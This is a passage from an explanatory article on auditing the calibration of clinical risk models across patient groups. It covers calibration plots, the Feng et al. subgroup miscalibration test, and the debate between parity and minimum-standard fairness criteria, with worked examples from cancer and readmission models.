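An audit of these three measures would find no difference between the groups. On the plots, however, the curve for women before menopause passes through the upper left part at a score of 8%. A third of these women receive that score, which steers them towards conservative surgery, but their true risk is 14%. Advanced surgery for all 400 would have treated 56 more cancers and led to 344 unnecessary operations. That is about six per cancer, and a 10% threshold allows up to nine. After menopause, the only error is at a score of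 40%, where the true risk is 49%, and advanced surgery is the right choice at either risk.

The bands show how much of the error could be due to chance, which none of the three numbers measures. Before menopause, the 95% interval at a score of 8% runs from about 11% to 18%, entirely above the threshold, so the hospital has good evidence that it should recalibrate the model for these women. After menopause, the interval at a score of 40% runs from 39% to 59%, so that error may be due to chance. At a score of 8%, the model looks perfectly calibrated for the older women, but the interval runs from 4% to 15%, so the data can't rule out the same problem that the younger women have. The hospital needs data from more patients to find out.

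### Objections to plots

A calibration plot depends on the choice of smoother, but so does the ICI, and ECE depends on the choice of bins. A plot lets the reader see the effect of that choice. A curve that overfits a few patients looks ragged and has a wide confidence band, while the same overfitting only makes the ICI larger.

The complaint that people judge plots by eye is harder to answer, because two readers can look at the same curve and disagree about whether the model is good enough. Significance tests don't settle the matter. Van Calster and colleagues call the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed events across bins, outdated because its result shows neither the direction nor the size of an error and depends on the sample size. In 100 patients with a risk of 10%, an error of five percentage points will often not be significant, while in a million patients an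 error of 0.1 percentage points will be. The nursing home study had a related problem with discrimination. The largest gap in average AUC between racial groups ranged from about 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the model and how far ahead it predicted, yet the differences were statistically significant for every activity. It is better to decide before seeing the data how large an error near the threshold would change care, and then compare the band with that limit.

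Summary numbers are useful beside the plots if they have confidence intervals. Matos and colleagues found that fairness metrics rarely come with them, although groups often differ greatly in size. For each group, a helpful set would be the signed average error, the ECE divided into overestimation and underestimation, and an ICI corrected for sample size. Such numbers are easier than plots to compare across many models, and regular monitoring over time needs them. Matos and colleagues cite a study by Davis and colleagues in which the gap in accuracy between Black and White patients widened over the years for a model that predicts pneumonia in surgical patients in the US veterans' health system. Van Calster and colleagues accept the O:E ratio and calibration slope alone when developers test a model on the population it came from, but they put more weight on full calibration checks when the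 population is new.

Plots also become unmanageable when there are many groups. Two sexes, six age bands and five ethnic groups make 60 combinations, or 125 groups if the auditor also counts each characteristic alone and in pairs. In a data set of 10,000 patients, the 60 combinations would average about 170 patients each. Matos and colleagues give the example of an 80-year-old Black woman, whose disadvantages may not appear in separate checks of age, race and sex. She belongs to seven of the 125 groups, and the model could be well calibrated in six and badly wrong in the seventh.

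### A test for groups that nobody thought to plot

*Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test for such groups without listing them. Dominique and colleagues applied this test to the melanoma model. The analyst sets a tolerance δ, such as five percentage points, and tests whether any patients' true risk differs from their predicted risk by more than δ. The version for underestimated risk has four steps.

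1. On part of the data, the analyst fits several auxiliary models that predict the error, y − s, from the patient's characteristics and the score.
2. The analyst sorts the remaining patients by predicted error, with the largest predicted underestimate at the top.
3. Going down the list, the analyst keeps a running total of (y − s − δ) × predicted error and notes its peak. The test statistic is the highest peak that any auxiliary model produces.
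4. The analyst simulates outcomes as if every patient's true risk were exactly s + δ, the worst case that the tolerance allows, and repeats step 3 many times. If the real peak is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, the model fails.

Suppose 1,000 patients all have a predicted risk of 10%, and the tolerance is five percentage points. The true risk is 20% for 200 of them and 10% for the rest. If an auxiliary model ranks those 200 first, and we ignore the weights, the running total rises by an average of 0.05 per patient (0.20 − 0.15) to a peak of 10, then falls by an average of 0.05 per patient to −30. A test that used only the final total would miss the group. The peak is only slightly easier to detect, because chance variation over 200 patients at the edge of the tolerance has a standard deviation of about 5, and searching for the highest peak raises the detection threshold further.

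In simulations, Feng and colleagues compared their test with five others on a misspecified logistic regression and a random forest, with tolerances of 2.5 to 7.5 points. Their test detected miscalibration most often in every setting, and tests that used only the predicted risk did worst. Auxiliary random forests were poor at finding a random forest's errors, probably because the audited model had already learned the patterns a forest can find. Another kind of auxiliary model did better, so an auditor should use more than one kind.

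Feng and colleagues then audited a model of unplanned readmission within 30 days at a San Francisco hospital, using 2,000 to 8,000 patients and a tolerance of five points. The test detected overestimated risk. The running total rose only briefly before it fell, which suggests that the affected group was small. To find out who was in it, they ranked the variables by shuffling, as Dominique and colleagues later did. Predicted risk mattered most, followed by the patient's number of contacts with the hospital, which few auditors would use to define a fairness group. The test in effect selected which calibration plots to draw, and those plots, split by the most important variables, confirmed the result.

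A calibration test doesn't replace a plot for each group. A failed test shows that some error exceeds the tolerance, not how large the error is or whether it lies near a treatment threshold. A passed test is weak evidence of good calibration when a group is small, as with the 22 images of type IV skin in the melanoma audit. The test also treats recorded outcomes as correct, so it can't detect that a model is calibrated to cost instead of need. But it works with thousands of patients, while methods that identify and repair every miscalibrated subgroup typically need tens or hundreds of thousands.

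### Equal errors or acceptable errors

Auditors disagree about what to require once they know each group's error. Some require parity, meaning similar errors in every group, while others require a minimum standard, meaning an acceptable error in every group even if some groups do better. Matos and colleagues favour the minimum standard, citing a 2024 law review article in which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticise "levelling down". Chris Russell is an author of both papers.

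Their objection to parity is easy to see with three versions of a model.

| Version | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Levelled down | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Improved | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

An auditor who minimizes the gap between groups will choose the levelled-down version, which helps nobody, while one who requires an error of at most 0.020 in every group will choose the improved version. The penalty in the prostate cancer study had a similar levelling-down effect.

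Defenders of parity can point out that the smaller group's error in the improved version is still more than three times as high. Matos and colleagues accept that unequal benefit can be a problem even when every group gains, and that the groups that gain least may be the first to suffer when a model's performance declines. Someone also has to choose the minimum, and a developer with an interest in the model may choose a lenient one. In practice, parity also requires a choice, because real groups never have exactly equal errors and an auditor must decide how large a gap to allow.

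Differences in calibration between groups are easier to fix than differences in discrimination. A model may rank one group's patients poorly because doctors have measured too little about them, and adjusting the scores won't fix that. But developers can correct calibration for one group without worsening it for the others, if the model is allowed to use group membership and each group has enough patients.

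The conflict returns when the model is not allowed to use group membership. Suppose 900 patients from one group and 100 from another have the same score, with true risks of 8% and 12%. A model fitted to all of them together predicts 8.4%, which is 0.4 points too high for the larger group and 3.6 too low for the smaller one. Parity requires a prediction of 10%, with an error of two points for both groups. A minimum standard that limits each group's error to three points requires only 9%, with errors of one point for the larger group and three for the smaller. Compared with that standard, parity adds a point of error for the larger group and removes one for the smaller. Statistics can't determine which is fairer, and the answer may depend on whether the smaller group is already worse off.

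One possible minimum standard is that the model should have a higher net benefit in every group than treating everyone or treating no one. Matos and colleagues recommend comparing net benefit by group when there is a clear clinical rationale. They describe a study of 477,558 people in UK Biobank by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, in which adding ethnicity to a diabetes model raised its net benefit for Asian and Black people at a threshold of 15%.

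However, this minimum standard is too easy to meet. In the ovarian cancer example, the model would pass for premenopausal patients because its net benefit is 0.122, compared with 0.111 for giving everyone advanced surgery, even though recalibration would raise its net benefit to 0.137. A stricter standard would limit the error at the treatment threshold, for example by requiring that patients with a predicted risk of 5% have a true risk between 4% and 6%.

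Parity audits and minimum standards also treat small groups differently. Many parity audits report a problem only when a difference is statistically significant, which rarely happens in a group of 100 patients, so small groups pass by default. A minimum standard that requires the whole confidence band to lie within the limit would instead fail them for having too few patients. For the limit of 4% to 6%, each group needs at least 1,800 patients with scores near 5%. Most hospitals don't have that many in every group, so they would have to pool data with others or warn doctors that nobody has verified the model's risk estimates for patients in the smaller groups.
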